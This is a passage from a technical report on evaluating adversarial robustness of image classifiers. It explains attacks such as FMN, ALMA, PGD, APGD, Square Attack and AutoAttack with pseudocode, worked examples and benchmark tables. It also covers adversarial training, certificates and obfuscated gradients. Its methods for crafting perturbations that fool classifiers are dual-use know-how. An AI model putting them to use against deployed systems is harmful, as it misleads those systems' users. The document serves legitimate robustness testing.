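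FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its result. Such scaling can make cross-entropy gradients vanish, so some attacks fail even though the network is no more robust. But FAB needs a gradient for every class. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, but Rony and colleagues, in their augmented Lagrangian paper, measured 1,000 backward passes for 100 iterations on ten-class problems. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they had to use a version that aims at chosen labels.

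### A limit that follows the boundary

The third approach limits the size of the perturbation to ε, lowering the limit after each success and raising it after each failure. This avoids both the penalty weight and the exact projection onto the boundary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues introduced the approach for ℓ2 as Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). Each iteration takes a gradient step of fixed length to raise the cross-entropy loss, multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the previous point was misclassified and by 1 + γ otherwise, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. With γ = 0.05, one rise and one fall multiply ε by 0.9975, so the limit still decreases slightly as the search moves back and forth across the boundary.

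DDN took under ten minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours. But DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues explain that forcing every perturbation to the full size ε hinders the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing few inputs.

Their fast minimum-norm attack, FMN, shrinks a perturbation only if it exceeds the limit. It uses the logit gap and works for all four norms. In this report's notation, the untargeted version is:

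```
δ ← 0, ε ← 0, best ← none
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the margin at x + δ
    if margin(x + δ) ≤ 0:                 # still correct
        if best is none:
            ε ← size(δ) + |margin| / dual_norm(g)
        else:
            ε ← ε × (1 + γ)
    else:                                 # an error
        if best is none or size(δ) ≤ size(best):
            best ← δ
        ε ← min(ε × (1 − γ), size(best))
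    δ ← δ + α × g / ‖g‖₂
    δ ← nearest perturbation to δ with size at most ε
    δ ← clip δ so that x + δ is valid
    reduce γ and α
return best
```

Until it finds a misclassified input, FMN limits the size of the perturbation using the same linear estimate as DeepFool. After that, it changes the limit by a small percentage, γ, at each step. Reducing γ and the step length α damps oscillation around the decision boundary.

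The table shows FMN running on the curved example under ℓ2, with α fixed at 0.5 and γ at 0.1 to keep the arithmetic short. The last column includes the perturbation in the same row.

| Step | Limit ε | Perturbation δ | Margin | Smallest error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | (0.447, 0.224) | −0.391 | none |
| 2 | 0.784 | (0.642, 0.450) | 0.069 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.705 | (0.520, 0.477) | −0.014 | 0.784 |
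| 4 | 0.776 | (0.520, 0.576) | 0.140 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.698 | (0.428, 0.552) | 0.008 | 0.698 |
| 6 | 0.629 | (0.364, 0.513) | −0.117 | 0.698 |
| 7 | 0.691 | (0.391, 0.570) | 0.001 | 0.691 |

At step 3, the limit of 0.705 is above the true radius of 0.690, so an error exists within the limit, but FMN misses it because δ still points in the wrong direction. The limit then rises, the direction improves, and at step 5 FMN finds an error within a smaller limit than the one at step 3. By step 7, the limit is within 0.3% of the true radius.

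FMN needs white-box access and a sensible step length, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. With too few steps, it can fail to find an input that the network misclassifies. In the augmented Lagrangian paper's tests on four MNIST networks, FMN's average ℓ2 success rate was 71% after 100 steps and 96% after 1,000. A tester can also start FMN from an input that the network already misclassifies, and a ten-step search then finds a point near the boundary before the main steps begin. A later variant, HO-FMN, automates the choice of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule.

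### Adjusting the penalty weight during the search

Penalty methods are slow because they finish one optimisation before trying the next penalty weight. Two later attacks update the weight at every step instead. One is the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), by Rony, Granger and colleagues. It minimises the perturbation size plus a penalty on the right class's score lead over the best wrong class. ALMA divides this lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.

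A multiplier μ sets the penalty's slope at y = 0, and a second parameter, ρ, sets how sharply the slope changes on either side. The new multiplier is the slope at the current y. If μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 when the right class leads by 0.5 and 0.44 when it trails by 0.5. Using these values directly made the multiplier spike, so ALMA takes a weighted average of the old and new values. With 90% of the weight on the old value, the multiplier becomes 1.11 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. On one MNIST digit, this smoothing cut the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. If the attack has found no error and y has fallen by less than 5% in ten steps, ALMA raises ρ by 20%.

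Unlike methods that use a moving limit, ALMA never has to project onto a ball, so it can use measures of size that have no convenient projection. One example is LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that another neural network extracts from them. The tester must supply a rough expected perturbation size to set the first step. ALMA found errors on every ImageNet image tested under ℓ1, but with 100 steps its median perturbation was 19.8, compared with 8.4 for FMN, which found errors on 94% of them.

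*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) treats the search as a two-player game. One player changes the perturbation to reduce a weighted sum of its size and a smooth loss. The other changes the weights in that sum, shifting weight towards the loss while the network is right and towards the size once it is wrong. The second player can directly check whether the network's label is correct, because it doesn't need a gradient. Since the two players optimise different functions, theory guarantees only a weak kind of equilibrium, not the smallest perturbation.

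The basic version, PDGD, uses ordinary gradients and suits ℓ2. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) also handles norms that have corners or, like ℓ0, no useful gradient. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then applies a proximal operator, a formula that makes the perturbation smaller while keeping it close to its previous value. The table shows the result of applying each operator to (0.3, −0.4, 0.01, 0) with a strength of 0.02.

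| Norm | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | sets entries below √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 to zero | (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
| ℓ1 | moves every entry 0.02 towards zero | (0.28, −0.38, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | shortens the whole perturbation by 0.02 | (0.288, −0.384, 0.0096, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | reduces only the largest entry | (0.3, −0.38, 0.01, 0) |

These operators need little compute compared with a pass through the network. Matyasko and Chau ran PDPGD for 500 steps, which took about as much compute as a 500-step run of PGD, a standard attack for a fixed limit on perturbation size. One PDPGD run covers every limit. However, they tuned the learning rate for each network and data set, and used up to 100 random starts.

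For ℓ0, σ-zero replaces the count of changed inputs with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), which has a gradient. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the perturbation in the table scores 2.07 instead of 3. The attack reduces both this sum and the correct class's lead, and after each step it sets perturbation entries below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the network misclassifies the input and falls otherwise. Like the other methods here, σ-zero needs gradients and can stop at a local optimum.

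### Turning a fixed-limit attack into a minimal-perturbation attack

Scionis and colleagues added a new attack in 2026, APGDmin, by modifying APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD raises the loss within a limit that the tester chooses. APGDmin keeps its gradient steps and projections, but moves the limit separately for each input:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary from the loss gradient, measured in the dual norm, and use it as the first limit.
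2. Take an APGD step and project the perturbation back within the limit.
3. After an error, shrink the limit towards the size of the best perturbation found. Otherwise, expand it.
4. Scale the step size in proportion to the limit, and make smaller changes to the limit as the run goes on.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best error.

Most of this loop is a worst-case-loss search. The same is true of DDN and of FMN, which Pintor and colleagues describe as looking for the most confident error within the current limit. All three rely on the inverse relation from the previous section, that the robustness radius is the smallest limit at which the largest margin reaches zero. Penalty methods, ALMA and PDPGD balance the size of the change against the loss without a hard limit, while DeepFool and FAB aim directly at an estimated boundary.

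The simplest way to use the inverse relation is bisection. The tester starts with a limit at which a fixed-limit attack succeeds, tries half that limit, and keeps whichever half of the range should contain the radius. Narrowing a range of 5.12 to 0.01 takes nine complete runs of the attack. FMN and APGDmin change the limit after a single gradient step and carry the perturbation over instead of starting again.

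Rony and colleagues included bisection in their ALMA experiments, using a targeted version of APGD. The table gives their ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three networks, with passes counted per image.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 78,081 | 78,079 | 0.40 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 7,976 | 7,974 | 0.40 |
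| FAB, 100 steps | 201 | 1,000 | 0.41 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.42 |
| FMN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| APGD with bisection | 5,345 | 5,321 | 0.38 |

Bisection matched the best median here but used more than five times as much compute as ALMA. On MNIST it did worse than ALMA, with a median of 2.52 against 1.61, despite using about 12 times as many passes. When size was measured with LPIPS, bisection around a different fixed-limit attack gave a CIFAR-10 median about nine times ALMA's with similar compute.

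Bisection can go wrong by treating every failed run as proof that no damaging change exists within the limit. Suppose the radius is 0.3 and the attack wrongly fails at a limit of 0.4. Bisection discards everything below 0.4 and cannot return, so its final answer will be too high. FMN recovered from such a failure at step 3 of the example because its limit can fall again after any success, though it can still settle on the wrong part of a boundary. Bisection's advantage is that it works with any fixed-limit attack, including one that only submits queries, and needs no new algorithm.

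The 2026 pool that Scionis and colleagues assembled contains seven solvers. FMN and PDPGD cover all four norms, and APGDmin covers all but ℓ0. ALMA handles ℓ1 and ℓ2, DDN and PDGD handle ℓ2, and σ-zero handles ℓ0. Each run gets 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes combined. The existing solvers use their default settings, except that PDPGD has a different proximal operator for ℓ0. The pool omits L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and FAB, although FAB is still one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. All seven solvers rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues caution that the pool can't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without gradients.

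## How the largest error within a limit is found

Attacks for the worst-case-loss form keep the tester's limit fixed and use every step to increase the output deviation or a proxy loss for it. The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Let J(δ) be the loss at x + δ, and let g be its gradient at δ = 0. For small perturbations,

J(δ) ≈ J(0) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

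As in the linear case earlier, an ℓ∞ limit lets every entry move by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The exact answer for the linearised loss is therefore

δ = ε × sign(g),

which raises it by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward and one backward pass.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case, because the loss depends on a single linear score and always rises as that score moves toward the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM with a limit of 0.25 raised to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear, but FGSM with the same limit still caused one that they trained to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of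 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner stress, however, that FGSM is fast but not optimal.

A classifier with two inputs shows how the single step can fail. Suppose its margin is

M(δ) = δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 2δ₂² − 0.31,

with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and no other bounds. The gradient at zero is (1, 0.4), so FGSM returns (0.3, 0.3). The linear estimate of the margin there is 0.11, an error, but the true margin is −0.07 and the classifier is still right. Raising δ₂ helps only up to 0.1 and then does harm. The best permitted perturbation is (0.3, 0.1), with a margin of 0.01.

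### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Despite its name, an attacker uses it to climb the loss:

1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random permitted perturbation.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step of length α. Under ℓ∞, add α to every entry with a positive gradient and subtract α from every entry with a negative one. Under ℓ2, move a distance α along the gradient.
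4. Project back onto the permitted set. Under ℓ∞, this means cutting each entry off at −ε or ε, then cutting each pixel off at 0 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the step budget runs out or the network makes an error.
6. If there was no error, restart from a new random perturbation.

FGSM is PGD with one step of length ε, starting from zero. The table shows three steps of PGD on the same classifier, starting from zero with α = 0.2.

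| Step | Gradient | After the step | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.11 |
| 2 | (1, −0.4) | (0.4, 0) | (0.3, 0) | −0.01 |
| 3 | (1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.01 |

Step 4 returns to (0.3, 0), and the search then alternates between two points on either side of the best one. More steps won't help, but restarting from another point can. From (−0.1, 0.05), the search follows the same rule to (0.1, 0.25) and then to (0.3, 0.05), where the margin is 0.005 and the classifier is wrong.

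Such loops are common in real networks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the search as soon as it revisits a point. With a fixed step and no momentum, each move depends only on the current point, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. On five ImageNet networks, this rule cut the number of steps by 42% to 92% and gave exactly the same accuracy as full runs of 1,000 steps. On two CIFAR-100 networks, it cut the number by less than 2%. When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on each of the 12 networks.

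Restarts also give some evidence of how close the attack comes to the largest possible loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, yet their losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. But all the restarts can miss higher losses for the same reason, such as an unsuitable step length or loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame those two choices for many cases in which PGD made a network look more robust than it was.

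PGD also needs a projection that is easy to compute. Liang and colleagues note that most measures of size other than ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have no formula for this projection. Their alternative, PWCF, avoids projection by using a general solver for constrained problems. It also reports how far the result breaks the constraints and how close the result is to a point where the loss levels off, so the tester can tell whether to continue.

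### An automatic step length

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, and shortens it when progress stalls. Each move is 75% the new projected step and 25% a repeat of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the rule checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step length if either of these conditions holds:

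- Fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step length did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since.

After halving α, the search restarts from the best point so far. Long early stages let it explore the permitted set before it settles on one area. In the two-input example, the moves between (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0.2) never raise the margin, so the first condition holds. The search then halves α to 0.1, restarts from (0.3, 0), and moves directly to (0.3, 0.1), the best permitted perturbation.

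Testers compare attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the network still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD left lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 networks.

Doldo and colleagues instead found that fixed-step PGD beat APGD on five of seven networks. However, their APGD results look too weak. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report a robust accuracy of 69.4% after five APGD runs of 100 steps, but Croce and Hein got 61.7% from a single run at the same limit. Fixed-step PGD gave 62.0%, so the two methods may be about equally strong on that network.

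### What the loss rewards

The perturbations a search can find depend on the loss it uses. The usual choices are cross-entropy, the margin, and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced. DLR is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, the same scaling that ALMA uses. The table shows all three losses for the scores a network might give after three different perturbations of a cat photograph.

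| Perturbation | Cat | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **0.55** | −1.0 | −1.00 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.2 | −2.0 | 0.38 | **−0.8** | −0.16 |
| C | 6.0 | 4.5 | −9.0 | 0.20 | −1.5 | **−0.10** |

The network is right in all three cases, and each loss is highest for a different perturbation. Cross-entropy is highest for A because two wrong classes share much of the probability. The margin is highest for B, where the correct class has the smallest absolute lead over a wrong class. DLR is highest for C, where that lead is smallest relative to the spread of the scores. Like the margin, DLR is above zero only when the network is wrong.

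Cross-entropy has a more serious weakness on confident inputs. If p is the probability of the right class, its gradient is

−(1 − p) × (gradient of the right score) + the sum, over wrong classes, of (class probability × gradient of its score).

As p approaches 1, every weight in this expression approaches zero. For cat, dog and fox scores of 4.1, 2.6 and 0.3, p is 0.80 and the first weight is 0.20. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves every label unchanged but reduces the first weight to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the signs of the gradient, so it can work with a tiny gradient. But when the gradient is rounded to zero, its sign is also zero and the search doesn't move.

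This happened with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. APGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with DLR aimed at chosen wrong classes. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

The margin avoids this problem, but its gradient still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, an effect that DLR removes. Across the 43 networks, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

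Changing the loss during the search can also help. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. A refined version adds a few early steps that push the input away from its tenth most likely class. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 network.

| APGD version | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) |
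|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| The same, refined | 67.44% | 275 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| DLR aimed at several classes in turn | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The refined version came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. Running both lowered robust accuracy only to 67.25%, so the refined version's main benefit is speed.

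### Searching without gradients

A tester who can only query the network could estimate its gradient by changing one input at a time, but this takes n + 1 queries for n inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so one PGD step would take 3,073 queries.

Random search looks for a perturbation that raises the loss without estimating the gradient. It starts from a permitted perturbation, changes part of it at random without exceeding the limit, and queries the network once. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, does this by changing square patches of pixels. It usually makes at most 5,000 queries, which is too few to estimate two gradients for a 32 by 32 image.

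The method uses the network's scores to find changes that increase the loss, so it does not work if the network returns only a label. In that case, a tester can instead start from an input the network already gets wrong and move it towards the original, which is a minimal-perturbation search.

Random search is also useful when gradients are available, because vanishing gradients don't affect it. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack was usually weaker than APGD on CIFAR-10, but it was the strongest or tied for strongest of four attacks on all nine MNIST networks.

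### AutoAttack

No single attack worked well on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into a package called AutoAttack. An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks finds an error within the limit. The three attacks that use gradients take 100 steps per run.

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run and accepts any wrong label. It was the strongest of the four on networks with random components.
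- APGD with DLR makes nine runs, each aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. It was usually the strongest on photographs and had the mildest failures.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation instead of the highest loss, also tries nine classes.
- Square Attack makes one run of 5,000 queries and covers networks whose gradients mislead the others.

The table shows what each attack contributed on four networks, including one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

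| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the Xiao network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did better than either version of APGD. Accuracy under all four attacks combined is lower than under Square Attack alone because the attacks succeeded on partly different images. On the first network, accuracy is nearly the same under three of the four attacks, and running them all gains little.

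Networks with random components need different settings because the same input can get a different answer each time. For these networks, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every APGD step. They leave out FAB because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the network can undo the error.

AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four of its attacks at several limits. Some papers shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as ineffective on the networks it tests, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images.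 Robust accuracies from a shortened test are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

Scionis and colleagues list several successors to AutoAttack. Adaptive-AA tunes the attacks' settings automatically, Sparse-AA limits the number of changed pixels, and AutoAE sets the number of steps for each attack. All three test at one fixed limit, whereas the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues propose combine minimal-perturbation attacks to cover every limit at once. None of these alternatives has yet replaced AutoAttack as the default.

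### The inner step of adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network to withstand the perturbations that an attack finds. The version by Mądry and colleagues aims to minimise the average, over training inputs, of the largest loss within the limit. For each batch of images, training first runs an attack to approximate this largest loss, then updates the parameters as if the altered images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update, because it implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the ordinary gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed.

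The worst-case-loss form suits adversarial training because the limit is the same for every image, so a whole batch can go through the same number of steps together. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so training with ten PGD steps takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. The search can also stop at any time, because every projected point is within the limit and usually has a higher loss than the original image. A minimal-perturbation search that stops early may have found no perturbation that causes an error, or only one far larger than necessary.

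Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but finding them with L-BFGS was too slow for routine use. FGSM was fast enough to make this training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with equal weight on the loss for clean digits and the loss for FGSM-altered ones, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

However, a one-step attack is a risky substitute for the inner maximum. FGSM finds the worst case only where the loss is nearly linear, and training can teach the network to resist that one step while other permitted perturbations remain harmful. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 61.6% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255. With a limit of 8/255, such a network classified 84.9% of clean images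 correctly but none under AutoAttack. Training with a modified one-step method based on a different norm gave a robust accuracy of 42.4%.

PGD comes closer to the inner maximum, though developers usually stop it after a few steps. Liang and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of that maximum can move the parameters in the wrong direction. They add that training with PGD under one norm may protect a network only against the patterns of change used in training.

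Training for too long can also reduce robustness even as the training loss keeps falling. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) therefore runs PGD on a separate set of images after every pass through the training data and stops training when performance on them gets worse. It uses APGD and AutoAttack only on the finished network. This makes sense because the final test needs stronger attacks, which would take too long to run after every pass.

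### When the limit is too large

If the limit is far above an input's robustness radius, errors are easy to find, and the one the attack returns may reveal little about the network's weakest point. In the two-input example, the radius under ℓ∞ is 0.29. Errors fill about 0.3% of the permitted square when the limit is 0.3 and about 14% when it is 1. A test that only counts errors gives them all equal weight.

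Maximising a loss does rank these errors, but not by size. Suppose a network mistakes a cat for a dog when δ₁ exceeds 0.2 and for a fox when δ₂ exceeds 0.3, with margins of

dog: δ₁ − 0.2, and fox: 5δ₂ − 1.5.

The network's weakest point is the confusion with dogs, at a radius of 0.2. A search with a limit of 0.25 finds it, because the dog margin can reach 0.05 while the fox margin is still negative. With a limit of 1, the dog margin can reach 0.8 but the fox margin can reach 3.5, so the largest error is a confusion with foxes. The exact solution is then δ₂ = 1 with any permitted value of δ₁, and taking it as the network's main weakness would give the wrong class and the wrong input.

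Stopping PGD at the first error gives a smaller perturbation, but the step length limits how small it can be. If PGD starts from zero under ℓ∞ and takes steps of ε/4, where ε is the limit, every entry of the perturbation is a multiple of ε/4, except at pixels clipped to black or white. With ε = 8/255, a typical run can't return a perturbation smaller than 2/255, even if the smallest one that causes an error is a tenth of that size.

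Too large a limit also makes networks hard to compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack brought nearly all image classifiers without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so it used a combination of FGSM and PGD instead. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but part of the spread may come from the attack missing more errors on some networks than on others. Keeping AutoAttack and lowering the limit would separate the networks without adding that uncertainty.

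## What a search result shows, and what a proof adds

An attack returns the worst perturbation it found, and the true worst case is at least as bad. An imperfect search therefore makes the network look safer than it is, because it overstates the robustness radius and understates the worst-case error.

A certificate is a proof that bounds the same quantities from the other side, and it covers every permitted perturbation, including those no search has tried. If a certificate rules out errors for perturbations up to size 0.21 and an attack has found an error at 0.30, the radius lies between the two. A better attack or a tighter proof may narrow this range.

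| Quantity | A search gives | A certificate gives |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius R(τ) | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Worst-case error L(ε) | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Robust accuracy | an upper bound | a lower bound |

The middle column assumes that the perturbation is genuine. A tester can confirm this by measuring the perturbation's size and running the network on the changed input.

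### How far a search can miss

On a small enough network, a tester can compute the true radius and see how far an attack overstates it. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They tested ten digits with nine wrong labels each, starting each time from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. The verifier Reluplex then repeatedly either found a smaller perturbation or proved that none existed below a given size, until they knew the radius to within 0.001.

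Under ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 in size and the smallest possible ones averaged 0.038. But in many cases the smallest perturbation was 30% to 40% smaller than the attack's, because the attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. Taking random steps before the search did little to help, so a tester who relies on random restarts might never notice the error.

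The same method can test a defence. Adversarial training raised the average minimum perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165 in the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the network. No future attack can find a smaller perturbation in these cases, but the result covers only a tiny network and the cases that the verifier could finish.

### One solver for both forms

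For larger networks, testers usually have to compare one search with another. Liang and colleagues ran their general solver, PWCF, on both forms of the problem. An image with n input values has 2n validity conditions, which slow general solvers badly. PWCF combines them into one condition by taking the ℓ2 length of the list of violations, which is zero only when every pixel is valid. It runs briefly from ten random starting points and continues from the best. It stops when the constraint violation and the remaining slope are small enough, or when it reaches an iteration limit.

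Most attacks stop after a preset number of steps, even if they are still improving. Liang and colleagues ran two AutoAttack components, APGD and FAB, for up to 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 on images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They recorded when each attack found its best result. The default limit of 100 iterations usually stopped the search too early, and the number needed varied by image. Even the longer runs may have been too short for some images.

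They also measured robust accuracy for each solver separately and with all the successful perturbations pooled. They ran both APGD and PWCF with cross-entropy loss and with margin loss.

| Test | APGD, better loss | APGD, both losses | PWCF, both losses | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, limit 0.5 | 81.06% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, limit 0.03 | 67.71% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
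| ImageNet subset, ℓ2, limit 4.7 | 42.44% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ∞, limit 0.016 | 46.78% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

Pooling the solvers' results gave the lowest robust accuracy every time, so each solver alone had overstated it. But most of the drop came from running APGD with a second loss as well. Adding PWCF to the two APGD runs lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.4 percentage points.

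The solvers differed more on the minimal-perturbation form. Under ℓ1, FAB's median radius for 88 CIFAR-10 images was 10.50, compared with 7.29 for PWCF. Under ℓ2, the medians were 0.90 for FAB and 0.88 for PWCF, and under ℓ∞ the two solvers did about equally well. PWCF was roughly ten times slower than APGD. It was faster than FAB on average, except under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

### Checking one form against the other

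Liang and colleagues also tested PWCF under ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, where the ℓp size of a perturbation is the pth root of the sum of its absolute changes, each raised to the power p. They had no other solver to compare PWCF with in these two cases, so they used each form of the problem to check the other.

One experiment first used the minimal-perturbation form to estimate the radius for each of 60 CIFAR-10 images. It then ran the worst-case-loss form twice on the same network, with each image's limit set first to 0.8 and then to 1.2 times its estimated radius. If both searches were perfect, no image would fail at the lower limit and every image would fail at the higher one.

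| Norm | Robust accuracy at 0.8 × radius | Robust accuracy at 1.2 × radius |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect searches | 100% | 0% |
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The shortfalls at the lower limit correspond to one image under ℓ1.5 and four under ℓ8. For each image, the worst-case-loss search found an error at no more than 0.8 times the reported radius. The minimal-perturbation search had therefore overstated the radius by at least 25%, assuming the new perturbation stayed within its limit.

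The 13% at the higher limit is about eight images, and the 1% is about one. These images look robust but are not, because the minimal-perturbation search had already found an error for each of them well inside the limit. The worst-case-loss search missed these errors, which is no reason to doubt the estimated radius. PWCF's main weakness was therefore in finding the smallest perturbation under ℓ8 and in finding errors at a fixed limit under ℓ1.5.

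Perfect scores would not have proved that the radii were exact. An overstatement of less than 25% could go unnoticed, and both searches could miss the same perturbation because they use the same solver and gradients.

Liang and colleagues applied similar reasoning to attacks that measure perturbation size with LPIPS, the distance based on another network's features. On 85 images from the ImageNet subset, PWCF found radii far below 0.5, the limit used in earlier work, so a good attack at that limit should succeed on nearly every image. On the full validation set with the margin loss, PWCF succeeded on 100% of images, an existing penalty method on 97.0%, and an existing projection method on 38.5%. A faster version of the penalty method returned perturbations over the limit for 41.6% of images, which cannot count as successes.

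### Misleading gradients

Both forms of search can fail when the gradient gives no useful direction. Take the linear classifier with margin −1.5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, whose ℓ∞ radius is about 0.21. Suppose a defender rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before classification, with halves rounded up, and both original inputs are already multiples of 0.1. The margin now changes only in jumps, and its gradient between jumps is zero.

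Because the gradient is zero, PGD cannot move from the original input, and DeepFool and FMN, which divide by the size of the gradient, have an undefined first step. The defence has raised the radius only to 0.25, although a tester might conclude from these failures that it had worked. When both changes are 0.25, they round up to 0.3 and the margin is 0.6. Smaller changes round to at most 0.2 and leave the margin at −0.1 or below. With a limit of 0.3, about one random perturbation in 20 causes an error.

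Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on effects of this kind. They also developed attacks to get around them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient:

- It can include a step with no correct or usable gradient, such as the rounding above.
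- It can randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient changes from one run to the next.
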